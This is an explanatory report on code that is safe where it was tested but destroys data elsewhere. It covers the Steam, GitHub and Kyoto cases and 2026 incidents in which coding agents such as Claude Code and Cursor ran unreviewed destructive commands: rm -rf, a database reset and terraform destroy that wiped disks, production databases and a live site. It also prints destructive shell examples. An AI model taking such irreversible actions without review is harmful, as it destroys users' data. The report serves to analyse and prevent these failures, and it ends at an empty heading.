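# Environment-dependent hazards in AI-generated code that pass review and testing

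## What makes code safe in one environment and destructive in another

An environment-dependent hazard is a fault that is harmless on the machines where people check a program but destroys or corrupts data on another machine. The same code can behave differently on each machine because of its environment, which is everything outside the code that affects what it does, such as the variables (named values) it reads, the working directory (the folder it runs from), files, credentials, library settings and stored data. These hazards matter for AI-generated code because developers often accept it after a read-through and a passing set of tests, and the tests usually run in only one environment. Such faults are older than AI coding, and a hand-written example shows the mechanism well.

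### The Steam deletion line

In January 2015 a user called keyvin filed a bug report with Valve, the company behind the game store Steam. Steam's Linux version had deleted every file that keyvin's account owned, including the backups on a 3-terabyte external drive. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the report. The damage came from a line in a shell script, a file of commands that a program called a shell carries out in order:

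```
# Scary!
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Valve wrote the comment itself, as GamingOnLinux's *steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) pointed out. `rm` deletes files, `-r` extends the deletion to folders and their contents, and `-f` skips requests for confirmation. `$STEAMROOT` stands for the value of a variable that should hold the location of Steam's folder, and `*` stands for the names of the items in that folder. According to bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015), Valve meant the line to clear Steam's data before a fresh start.

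Unlike most programming languages, a shell treats such a line as text and replaces the special markers in it in stages. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes this process, called word expansion. The shell substitutes variables and the output of nested commands early, and expands patterns such as `*` later. By the time it works out what `*` matches, only the variable's text is left.

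That text came from an assignment near the top of the script:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace the same two lines of a script through a run that works and a run that fails. The only difference is that someone starts the script by its full path in the first run and by its bare name, from inside its own folder, in the second.

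| Step | Started as `/opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `update.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `$0`, the name used to start the script | `/opt/steam/update.sh` | `update.sh` |
| `${0%/*}`, the same text without its last slash and what follows | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh` (it has no slash to remove) |
| `cd`, which moves into that folder | succeeds | fails, because `update.sh` is not a folder |
| `echo $PWD`, which prints the current folder if `cd` succeeded | prints `/opt/steam` | never runs |
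| Value of `STEAMROOT` | `/opt/steam` | empty text |
| `"$STEAMROOT/"*` with the variable replaced | `/opt/steam/*` | `/*` |
| What `rm -rf` receives | the contents of Steam's folder | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/home` and the rest of the disk |

Many Linux systems have a safeguard that makes `rm` refuse to delete `/`, the top of the file system. It doesn't block `/*` because, as a reader explained in the comments at GamingOnLinux, the shell turns `/*` into a list of folders before `rm` runs, and `/` is not on the list. File permissions stop an ordinary user's account from deleting the operating system, bit-tech noted, but the account can still delete whatever that user owns on any connected drive.

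Strictly speaking, `STEAMROOT` was empty, not unset. An unset variable is one that was never given a value. GNU's *Shell Parameter Expansion* lists special notations that tell the two cases apart in the Bash shell, but a plain `$STEAMROOT` produces empty text in both. Bash raises no error when this happens, as ADMIN Magazine's *Small Wonders* stresses in its account of the Steam line. Bash's `-u` option, documented in GNU's *The Set Builtin*, makes it stop at an unset variable. If the failure happened as the table shows, `-u` would not have saved keyvin's files, because the script had set `STEAMROOT` to an empty value.

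It is less clear what emptied the variable on keyvin's machine. Keyvin had moved Steam's folder to another drive and left a link in the old place; Steam then failed to start, crashed and reinstalled itself. bit-tech blamed a missing data folder, which differs slightly from the sequence Lazarek and colleagues describe. A TechRaptor reporter reproduced the accident on Fedora 21, a version of Linux. A Techgage reporter could not reproduce it in a virtual machine running Linux Mint, another version, possibly because Steam kept its files in a different folder there. Valve told GamesBeat, in *Valve’s looking into file-erasing Steam bug on Linux*, that only a handful of users had reported the loss, all after moving their installation, and that its own staff could not reproduce it.

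Valve added checks anyway. By 17 January, a test version of Steam ran the deletion only if `STEAMROOT` was not empty, according to code that a reader posted at GamingOnLinux. Two days later, Valve's *Client Update* (2015) listed a fix for "a rare bug where Steam could delete user files when failing to start".

### The definition

A configuration is one particular setting of a program's environment. *E* is the set of configurations in which the program may plausibly run, and *C* is the smaller set in which somebody has checked it. The program has an environment-dependent hazard if it does no harm anywhere in *C* but destroys or corrupts data somewhere in *E* outside *C*. The trigger condition is the fact about the environment that turns the hazard into damage. The most important configuration is usually production, the live system that holds real data and serves real users. It is often missing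 from *C* because few teams are willing to test deletions on their customers' records.

In Steam's case, *C* presumably included machines where Steam was in its normal folder and started normally. *E* also included the machines of people who move a large folder of games to a bigger disk. The trigger condition was whatever left `STEAMROOT` empty.

The word "plausibly" matters because, as Lazarek and colleagues point out, almost any script does something dangerous in some pathological environment. Somebody could start even the Steam script under a name chosen to make its folder come out as `/home`, where users keep their files. A check that counted such cases would flag nearly every deletion, and people would soon stop reading its warnings. The boundary of *E* is therefore a matter of judgement, and competent engineers may draw it differently, but moving a games folder falls well inside it.

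The definition also depends on *C*, which is easier to miss. If Valve's developers had habitually started the script by its bare name from inside its folder, the same line would have been an ordinary but painful bug that somebody found on the first day. To tell whether code carries this kind of hazard, one has to know where people have run it and what those environments had in common, as well as what the code does.

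A deletion command can be destructive even when none of its variables are empty. Valve's Windows uninstaller deleted the folder that held Steam and everything else in it. A user who had installed Steam directly into `C:\Program Files\`, rather than into its own folder, could lose other programs too. Valve's support page, which GamingOnLinux quotes, told such users not to run the uninstaller. A check for empty text would not have stopped the deletion, because the variables were all set correctly and the danger came from other software being in the folder.

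### Why more tests in the same environment do not help

An automated test runs the code in some configuration and compares the outcome with what the developer expected. If the code always behaves the same way in a given configuration, rerunning the test in that configuration adds no new evidence. If `STEAMROOT` holds `/opt/steam` every time a test executes the deletion line, the line counts towards test coverage but has been tested only for that value.

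Suppose a program does no harm in 1,000 runs, each on a machine drawn at random from those of its users. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of runs) then gives 95% confidence that it does harm on fewer than about 0.3% of those machines. But 1,000 runs on one machine count as a single draw. If the tests vary the games, downloads or user names, those runs may provide plenty of evidence about how the program handles such differences, but they provide almost none about how it handles moved folders.

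An apparent exception is a test that can pass for months and then fail on the same machine because the disk has filled up or the date has changed. The new result comes from this unintended change in configuration, not from repeating the test.

Valve's investigation fits this pattern. Its staff knew about the deletion and had a description of what the user did, but could not reproduce it. Users commenting on the bug report found the dangerous line just by reading the script.

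### People wrote such code first

The Steam script dates from years before AI models could write useful programs, and similar failures came before it. Lazarek and colleagues list a 2001 updater for Apple's iTunes that wiped users' drives, and a 2011 installer for Bumblebee, a Linux tool for Nvidia graphics hardware, that deleted the system folder `/usr`. Unlike the Steam bug, the Bumblebee bug didn't need an unusual environment to do damage. It was a stray space in the deletion command, so one trial run on a disposable machine could have exposed it.

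A later loss at Kyoto University depended on a much rarer coincidence. Between 14 and 16 December 2021, a script on the university's supercomputer deleted about 34 million files, roughly 77 terabytes, belonging to 14 research groups. Kyoto University (2021) reported that it could not restore four groups' files from backup. The supplier, Hewlett Packard's Japanese arm, had updated a backup script that also deleted log files more than ten days old. According to the company's letter of apology, quoted by The Stack, the update renamed the variable used in the deletion command to make the script easier to read. TechSpot reported that the shell then reloaded the modified script mid-run, and the variable was undefined when the deletion command ran.

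Either version of that script would presumably have removed only old logs if it had run from start to finish. Replacing one version with the other during a run triggered the failure. A colleague comparing the two versions would have seen a sensible change of name.

### How code gets checked, and who writes it now

In code review, one of several checks before code reaches production, someone other than the author reads a proposed change and approves it or sends it back. The reviewer usually works from the text of the code, often only the changed lines, and has to imagine the environment it will run in. That would have been hard for the Steam script, because Lazarek and colleagues count 342 lines and 83 explicit branching points between the assignment of `STEAMROOT` and the deletion.

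Automated tests then run on each change, commonly on a machine that the team's tools rebuild with identical settings each time. Identical settings let teams repeat a failure and find its cause, but they also tend to shrink *C* to a single configuration.

In static analysis, one program takes another as input and reports errors without running it. Almost all programs get some static analysis from their compilers or interpreters, according to the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017). Because the code doesn't run, static analysis can in principle cover environments that no tester has set up. How far it does so depends on the tool. ShellCheck, the usual tool for shell scripts, had no rule for the Steam line in 2015 but has one now.

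The newest participant is the coding agent, an AI model that writes code and also runs commands, edits files and calls services. An agent can write a script and its tests, run the tests and report success within a few minutes. If it does all of that on one machine, then *C* is that machine, however many tests it ran. People may review the result afterwards, but the passing tests they see all come from that machine.

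### What the hazard is not

This report covers failures that damage data or the system, which excludes most of the failures that occur when code moves to a new machine. If a program cannot find its settings file and stops with an error, someone may spend an afternoon fixing it, but the data are intact and the message gives a place to start looking. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for shell scripts: at best a faulty script crashes a long-running task, and at worst it silently corrupts the system around it. Some crashes also cause corruption, since a program that crashes halfway through rewriting a file may leave the file incomplete, and this report includes them.

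Sabotage differs from these cases because somebody intends the harm. *Linux malware* (Vervloesem, 2009) describes a screen saver called WaterFall, offered on a popular site for desktop artwork, that secretly enlisted users' computers in attacks on other machines. A saboteur can also make code behave well under test and badly elsewhere, so behaviour alone may not show whether the harm was intended. A saboteur hides harmful code from reviewers, whereas Valve's programmer put a warning comment above it, so evidence that a check catches honest mistakes does not show that it would catch sabotage.

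A coding agent can also destroy data by running a command directly. For example, someone asks an agent to tidy up a project, and it uses live credentials to delete data before anyone has read the command. Most publicly reported incidents with AI are of this type. The cause may resemble that of an environment-dependent hazard, such as a wrong folder or database, but nobody reviewed or tested the command. The incident is therefore relevant to what an agent should have permission to do, but it is not evidence of what review or testing would miss. The same command would be an environment-dependent hazard if the agent wrote it into a script, a colleague approved the script, the tests passed, and the script wiped a customer's disk three months later.

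## The conditions that trigger the damage

Working code can become destructive when a variable is empty, as in the Steam script. The damage can also depend on which shell fills in a value, which folder a script starts from, which database an address points to, what records a tool has of things it created earlier, or when somebody replaces a file. In the AI losses below, agents ran the destructive commands directly, so those cases illustrate how trigger conditions work but don't show what reviewers and tests miss.

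### Nested quoting

Scripts often start a second shell and pass it a command as text. The outer shell processes that text before the inner one does, and the quotation marks around it determine which shell fills in the variables. The outer shell replaces variables inside double quotes before the inner shell starts, but leaves those inside single quotes for the inner shell to fill in.

```
sh -c 'rm -rf "$1"/*' _ /srv/app/cache       # inner shell fills in $1
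sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ /srv/app/cache     # outer shell fills in $1
```

`sh -c` starts the inner shell, and `$1` is a shell's first argument. The inner shell's first argument is `/srv/app/cache` (the `_` fills the program-name slot), so the first line empties that folder. In the second line, the outer shell inserts its own `$1`, which is normally unset in a terminal session. The inner shell then receives `rm -rf ""/*`, which is equivalent to `rm -rf /*`.

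The faulty line can still pass a test. Suppose the developer always runs the script containing it as `clear-cache.sh /srv/app/cache`. The outer shell's `$1` then happens to hold the right folder, and the script empties the cache as intended. If a colleague later schedules it to run nightly without the argument, the script will delete everything its account has permission to delete.

On 19 July 2026, an agent made this mistake on a computer that held archives of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The fullest account is The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, which draws on a report that Udaya Kumar P L, the director of the society's project to record old inscriptions, filed as GitHub issue 82165. Udaya was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear a web application's cache. Shortened, the agent's command was:

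```
find /var/www/pawtucket/app/tmp ... -name "*ache*" \
  -exec ... sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;
```

`find` looks for folders with "ache" in their names and starts an inner shell for each one, with the folder's path in place of `{}`. But the outer shell had already replaced `$1` with nothing, so the inner shell never used the path and started deleting from the top of the file system. The `2>/dev/null` at the end discarded any error messages. On a new test machine with no cache folder, `find` would have finished without starting the inner shell or reporting an error.

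The command ran in WSL2, a Linux system inside Windows that normally shows the Windows drives as folders under `/mnt`, so the deletion also reached the C: and D: drives. The society lost about 15% of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites. The agent noticed files were disappearing and tried to stop the command, but a safety filter in Claude Code blocked two attempts. The deletion ran for about four minutes until Udaya shut WSL2 down by hand.

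The agent's command started the inner shell as `www-data`, a web server account that normally has few rights. The CyberSec Guru's suggestion that the deletion gained administrator rights as it worked through the disk is doubtful, because deleting files does not give a program new rights. More likely, WSL2 by default let every Linux account use the Windows user's own rights on the Windows drives. That would explain the losses on C: and D:, but not the loss of databases inside Linux.

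The agent wrote the command that caused the loss and ran it on its own initiative, so nobody reviewed or tested it. The command was therefore not an environment-dependent hazard that passed review, though the same line in the `clear-cache.sh` script would have been.

A version of this fault occurs on Windows because the traditional command shell, `cmd`, does not treat a backslash before a quotation mark as Bash does. Users of Cursor, an AI code editor, have reported several losses in which an agent tried to delete one folder by directly running the Windows command `rmdir /s /q`. The forum post *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* attributes the loss to a path wrapped in `\"` marks, which made `cmd` act on the root of the drive. In *[Windows] Agent Shell*, another user describes a similar command on 28 July 2026 that should have removed a temporary folder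 but ran for 41 seconds and wiped the drive's root. A reply to a third post, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, called the scenario familiar. The damage depends on which shell reads the command, so a successful test in Bash is little evidence that the command is safe in `cmd`.

### Working directory

Many clean-up scripts move into a folder and then delete what is there:

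```
cd /srv/app/build
rm -rf ./*
```

On the test machine, `/srv/app/build` exists, and the script's second line removes old build files. On a server where the application is in a different folder, `cd` fails. Bash prints an error but, by default, still runs the next line, which empties the folder the script started in.

The folder a script starts in depends on what started the script. A developer at a terminal is often in the project's folder, where a loss is annoying but usually repairable. Cron, the standard Linux scheduler, starts jobs in the account's home folder. Systemd, which manages background services on most Linux machines, starts system services in `/` unless their settings specify another folder. In `/`, `./*` matches the same files as `/*`.

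A common repair is to join the lines, so that the deletion runs only if `cd` succeeds:

```
cd $BUILD_DIR && rm -rf ./*
```

The script checks that `cd` succeeds before deleting anything, which covers the case where the folder does not exist. But if `BUILD_DIR` is unset, the shell runs a bare `cd`, which succeeds and moves to the user's home folder. The script then deletes everything there except hidden files. A reviewer who checks only that the script handles a failed `cd` would approve this line.

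A program can also act on the wrong folder without using `cd`. Python's `shutil.rmtree("output")` deletes a folder called `output` inside the working directory. When the program runs from the project's folder, this removes files that it can generate again. Anywhere else, the call usually stops with an error because there is no `output` folder, but if there is one, it destroys somebody else's work. Names such as `output`, `data` and `build` are common enough to make that plausible.

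In a loss from September 2026, a path named the right folder, but links inside the folder led out of it. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the most detail. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. In simplified form:

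```
mirror\
    notes.txt                     an ordinary file in the copy
    data  ->  C:\project\data     a junction to the live project
```

The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to, but left the junctions in place. It logged 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were in the old mirror and the rest were in the live project, including files in its version history folder. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

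The cause is clear enough to treat this as a variant of the wrong-folder condition. The script would have done no harm on a mirror without junctions, so it would have passed any test on one. The language version can matter too, because Python's `shutil.rmtree` also emptied folders behind junctions on Windows until version 3.8. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a testing environment, which may have made the job look safe.

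Here the agent wrote a script but ran it immediately, without anyone reviewing it, so this was again a direct action. The evidence is also weak, because the explanation is the developer's own, Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale, and the Reddit post was no longer available when TechRadar published *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

Some clean-up losses have no trigger condition. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an August 2026 case in which the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to remove temporary files left by agents. Claude deleted his data while testing the script's safeguards. The article attributes the loss to a collision between variables, which sounds like an ordinary bug that would have done damage on almost any machine. A trial on a disposable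 machine would probably have exposed it.

### Credentials and connection strings

A program finds its database through a connection string, a line of text that gives the server's address, the database's name and usually a user name and password. Developers commonly keep it in a variable so that the same code can run in test and in production. Test suites often begin by emptying the database, as in this Python sketch for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system:

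```
db = connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"])
db.execute("DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE")    # delete every table
db.execute("CREATE SCHEMA public")          # start again with none
```

In the test environment, `DATABASE_URL` points to a scratch database, and these lines give every test the same starting point. If the variable points to the live database, they delete the customers' records. A check for missing values would not help, because the live database's URL is a valid value, and Python already stops with an error when `os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]` is unset.

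GitHub, the code-hosting service, lost its production database this way in November 2010. Its test suite destroyed and re-created the database before each run. According to GitHub's *Today’s Outage*, an engineer was upgrading the system that ran the tests automatically when a configuration error pointed it at production. Plushcap's summary of that post, *Today's Outage*, names the engineer as Chris Wanstrath and adds that GitHub restored most of the data from a backup but might have permanently lost some recent changes to pull requests (proposed code changes). In a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News (jlangenauer, 2010, *Cause of today's Github outage*), a commenter quoted tweets in which Wanstrath blamed whoever had written the company's testing system, then admitted to having written it.

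This is an environment-dependent hazard. A person wrote the code, and it presumably ran many times against the test database without harm. Whether or not a colleague had reviewed the reset step, the fault that day was in a setting, so rereading the test code would have revealed nothing new.

The loss of a Supabase database in July 2026 also came from a wrong address, but the command involved looks much less dangerous. Supabase is a company that hosts databases. The developer managed the database with Prisma, a tool that records changes to a database's structure as a series of files called migrations. To compare those files with the structure that the developer wants, Prisma may need a second, disposable database, the shadow database:

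```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "$SHADOW_URL"
```

Prisma empties the shadow database, replays the migrations there in order and compares the result with the desired structure. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma empties the database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The command is a harmless comparison, as the word `diff` suggests, when `SHADOW_URL` points to a scratch database, but if it points to production, the command erases the live data and leaves empty tables.

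*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal project and allowed it to run commands. About ten minutes into a session, the agent supplied the production address for a database reset, which affected all 22 tables. Two of them, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the outdated migration files did not include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources.

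The agent wrote the command and ran it without a separate review or test, so this was a direct action too. A team could easily turn it into an environment-dependent hazard, though, by putting the command in a script that reads `SHADOW_URL` from each machine's settings. A reviewer would see only the variable's name, and the script would work until somebody pasted the wrong address into those settings.

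Madden and Antipov disagree about the main cause. Madden, who writes for Prisma and is promoting a version with no shadow database, calls such losses failures of the tool. Antipov puts more weight on the agent's unrestricted access to production. Changing the tool or restricting access would have prevented this loss, but restricting access would also protect production from other tools. In another case Madden describes, an agent asked to change one field deleted 87 tables because the project's settings file pointed at production. Madden adds that the warnings in such tools often name the option that overrides them.

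### Missing state

Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, databases and networks, works from text files that describe what should exist:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" { ... }
```

The description does not identify a particular database. Terraform keeps that link in a separate state file, which records, for example, that `courses` is a certain database in a certain Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. `terraform apply` creates or changes resources until they match the description, and `terraform destroy` deletes the resources in the state file. The same two commands can therefore have very different effects:

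| State file in use | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Creates everything again, alongside what already exists | Has nothing to delete |
| Lists only accidental duplicates | Leaves the duplicates as they are | Deletes the duplicates |
| Lists the live site | Leaves the live site as it is | Deletes the live site |

(The middle column assumes that nobody has changed the description since the last run.)

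Alexey Grigorev, who runs the DataTalks.Club courses, encountered the conditions in all three rows in one evening. He describes it, writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two separate.

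Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without the file, Terraform began to build a second copy of everything when the agent ran `terraform apply`. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some of them. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it to compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then stopped deleting duplicates one by one and proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots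 that Grigorev had counted on as backups.

The database held two and a half years of course submissions, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. While the old state file was missing, `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the course platform. It could do so only after the agent restored the file, which would normally be the right way to repair a missing state. The trigger condition is therefore better described as a state file that does not match the job, with a missing file as the more obvious case.

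Grigorev teaches Terraform, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so lack of knowledge does not explain the loss either. He heard the agent's reason for the command but did not check what the command would delete. By default, Terraform lists the resources it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that wait. He later wrote that delegating these commands to the agent had removed the last safety layer.

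An agent again acted directly, but with a person watching. The corresponding environment-dependent hazard would be an approved script that ends with `terraform destroy` to remove a test system. It would work as intended until somebody ran it in a folder with the live system's state file, where it would destroy the live system instead.

### A script changed while it runs

Bash reads a script as it runs, keeping track of its position in the file, rather than loading the whole script first. If somebody overwrites the file during a long command, Bash continues from the same position in the new text. It can then run the first half of the old version followed by the second half of the new one.

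The following is a simplified illustration, not the script that Kyoto University lost its files to in 2021. The old version reads:

```
LOG=/backup/logs
run_backup
find "$LOG/" -mtime +10 -delete
```

The last line deletes files that are more than ten days old. The new version only changes the variable's name:

```
LOG_DIR=/backup/logs
run_backup
find "$LOG_DIR/" -mtime +10 -delete
```

Each version works in a test. If somebody installs the new one while `run_backup` is busy, Bash may run this sequence:

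```
LOG=/backup/logs                       # old version
run_backup                             # old version, still running
kup                                    # leftover letters from new line 2
find "$LOG_DIR/" -mtime +10 -delete    # new version, LOG_DIR is unset
```

The new first line is four characters longer than the old one, so Bash resumes four characters too early. It reports `kup` as an unknown command and continues. `LOG_DIR` was never set, so the last line searches the whole disk. Because the variable is unset, unlike the one in the Steam script, Bash's `-u` option would have stopped the script if the old version had enabled it.

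The dates in the university's first notice fit this mechanism. According to the translation in StorageNewsletter's *Kyoto University Lost 77TB of Research Data Due to “Accident” During Backup* (2022), the deletion began at 17:32 on 14 December and affected files that nobody had updated since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly eleven days earlier. `find` ignores part-days when it works out a file's age, so the test `-mtime +10` first matches at eleven days. The age limit apparently still worked even though the folder was wrong. If so, the script deleted older results but not the files that researchers were using that week.

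Staff at Hewlett Packard's Japanese arm wrote the script, long before coding agents. It is not clear whether a colleague reviewed the change. In the letter quoted by The Stack, the company told the university that it had not been aware of the side effects of overwriting a running script. According to Silicon Republic's *Software error causes 34m research files to be lost at Kyoto University*, the company took full responsibility and blamed its release procedure. This environment-dependent hazard is awkward to test for because a test would have to replace the script in the middle of a run. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* (2022) confirms the loss and shows that the university suspended backups after the incident and resumed them only from 31 January, after taking measures to prevent a repeat.

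Whether the damage occurs depends partly on how someone installs the update. Copying new text into the existing file changes the file that Bash is reading, while moving a complete new file into its place leaves Bash reading the old one. Both methods give the same result when the script isn't running, so an engineer could use the risky one for years without noticing a difference.

### Questions that expose each condition

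Of these losses, only GitHub's and Kyoto University's came from code that had worked in its usual environment and did harm when a condition changed, and people wrote both programs. The closest AI example is a near miss that David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, described to Nolan. The AI-written code looked valid but relied on wrong assumptions about the surrounding system. Loker said it might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database. Such an outage would not necessarily have destroyed any data.

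The conditions themselves do not depend on who wrote the code, and neither do the questions that a reviewer can ask about them:

| Condition | Harmless case | Harmful case | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested quoting | The outer shell's `$1` happens to hold the right folder, or `find` matches nothing | The outer shell's `$1` is unset, or a different kind of shell reads the quotation marks | Which shell fills in each variable, and what value does it have there? |
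| Working directory | `cd` succeeds, and everything in the folder belongs to it | `cd` fails or goes to the home folder, or links lead out of the folder | Which files would this delete if it started somewhere else, and can it follow links? |
| Credentials and connection strings | The address names a scratch database | The address is valid but names the live database | What would stop this code if somebody gave it the production address? |
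| Missing state | The state file lists only the resources that the team wants to delete | The file is missing, or lists the live system | Which real resources does the state file list at this moment? |
| Script changed while it runs | Somebody installs the update while the script is idle | Somebody overwrites the file during a run | What would the second half of the new version do after the first half of the old one? |

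## How often AI-written code carries these hazards

No published study gives the share of AI-written code that carries an environment-dependent hazard. Calculating it would require a count of the programs examined, a count of those that are hazardous, and a list of the environments where the programs will plausibly run.

The hardest part of measuring how often AI-written code carries these hazards is deciding which environments to consider, because two careful researchers could choose differently and report different rates for the same code. Suppose that 1,000 AI-written clean-up scripts have all passed their tests. Ten of them destroy data if a variable is unset, and another 30 do so if they start in the wrong folder. The rate is 1% if researchers consider only unset variables and 4% if they consider both conditions.

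Even an agreed rate would not say how often people lose data, because many hazards never meet their trigger condition. For a script picked at random:

*chance of loss = chance that it carries a hazard × chance that a hazardous script meets its trigger condition*

If 4% of scripts carry a hazard and one in 50 of those meets its trigger condition, about one script in 1,250 destroys data. The studies below provide some evidence on how many scripts carry a hazard, but very little on how often those scripts meet the trigger condition.

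### Scripts that work but fail ShellCheck

For shell scripts, the closest measurement comes from BashBench, a set of 952 Bash tasks. Yu, Wang and colleagues built it to evaluate a model they had trained to write more robust scripts (*BashCoder-R1*, 2026). Most tasks need a single command, but 179 need a multi-line script. A script met the benchmark's three criteria if Bash could parse it, it passed a functional test, and ShellCheck reported no issues. An AI model wrote the functional tests, and people checked every one.

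These are some of the results for the 179 longer scripts:

| Model | Passed the functional test | Met all three criteria | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91.06% | 11.17% | 79.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.06% | 56.42% | 34.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.39% | 60.89% | 28.50 |
| BashCoder-R1 | 93.85% | 73.18% | 20.67 |

Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 179 scripts, 62 worked in the test but failed another criterion, which accounts for the model's gap of about 35 points. Only four of the 179 had syntax errors, so at least 58 of the 62 must have failed ShellCheck. Careless prompting probably doesn't explain these failures, since the sample prompt that Yu and colleagues print asks for error handling and best practices.

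The gap may overstate the share of scripts with a hidden hazard, because many of the 62 may be harmless. The benchmark fails a script for any ShellCheck finding, including minor notes. One DeepSeek script that counted lines in files passed its test but failed overall because it used `read` without the `-r` option, which matters only if the input contains backslashes.

The gap also leaves out hazards that ShellCheck cannot see. This script resets a PostgreSQL database, as in the earlier Python example:

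```
#!/bin/bash
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c 'DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE'
```

The quoting is correct, so ShellCheck has nothing to flag, but the script erases the customers' records if `DATABASE_URL` points to production. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ShellCheck misses "environment-specific failures that only manifest at runtime". The 35 points are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of hazardous scripts.

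The table is better evidence of how little the functional tests detect. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed 163 of them, but only 20 of Qwen's scripts met all three criteria, compared with 101 of Claude's. Each test ran in a new temporary folder with invented files and stand-ins for outside programs, so *C*, as defined earlier, contained a single, very clean configuration.

BashCoder-R1's smaller gap is hard to interpret because its training rewarded scripts that had no ShellCheck findings. The model clearly learned to avoid these findings, but the benchmark did not test whether its scripts would also destroy less data on an unfamiliar machine.

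Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and the stronger models it has released since may well have a smaller gap. BashBench has no human-written scripts for comparison, so it cannot show whether the 35-point gap is unusually bad.

### The same command through another shell

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the environment on purpose, but for only one of the trigger conditions, nested quoting. It gives models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact piece of text to a file. Fourteen are harmless controls, and the other 42 involve quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or other characters that a shell may interpret. A checking program compares the resulting files with what the task required.

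Li and colleagues first ran each model's command directly in Bash. They then placed the same command, unchanged, inside double quotes in a second `bash -c` command, so that an outer shell processed it first. The Mythic Society lost its files to a command with this structure. Across eight model configurations, the extra shell lowered the success rate by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Sending the commands over SSH, the standard tool for running commands on another machine, produced the same drop for seven configurations and differed by one task for the eighth.

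In another part of the experiment, the models received one additional sentence saying that their command would pass through an extra shell. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, completed these numbers of tasks:

| What the model knew | Command run directly | Command run through an extra shell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an extra shell | 53 of 56 | 17 of 56 |
| That there would be an extra shell | 31 of 56 | 51 of 56 |

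With the warning, GPT-5.6-sol added the escaping that the outer shell needed. But that escaping made many of the commands fail when Li and colleagues ran them directly. Someone who tested each set of commands only in the configuration it suited would see scores of 53 and 51, and might conclude that the extra shell hardly mattered.

The warning helped six of the eight configurations, by 30.4 to 60.7 points, and did not help the other two. At their best settings, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 completed all 56 tasks once warned about the extra shell, so the main problem for the strongest models is missing information rather than an inability to quote correctly. Longer reasoning did not make up for the missing information. When Li and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of models that had not received the warning, the success rate through the extra shell changed by at most 5.4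 points.

Commands that work directly but fail through an extra shell are a problem in code that people keep and reuse, because the author of a script may not know that a colleague will later paste part of it into an SSH command. The failures can also go unnoticed, since between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed runs, depending on the configuration, returned the exit code for success. ShellCheck flagged only 34.6% of the commands that worked directly but failed through the extra shell.

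QuoteBench measures how often commands fail when they have to handle awkward text in an unexpected shell. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. Li and colleagues chose the tasks to cover known kinds of quoting failure, and they say that estimating prevalence would take a different study. A failure in the benchmark usually produces a file with the wrong contents, and much less often causes damage as severe as an emptied disk.

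### Missing packages and wrong versions

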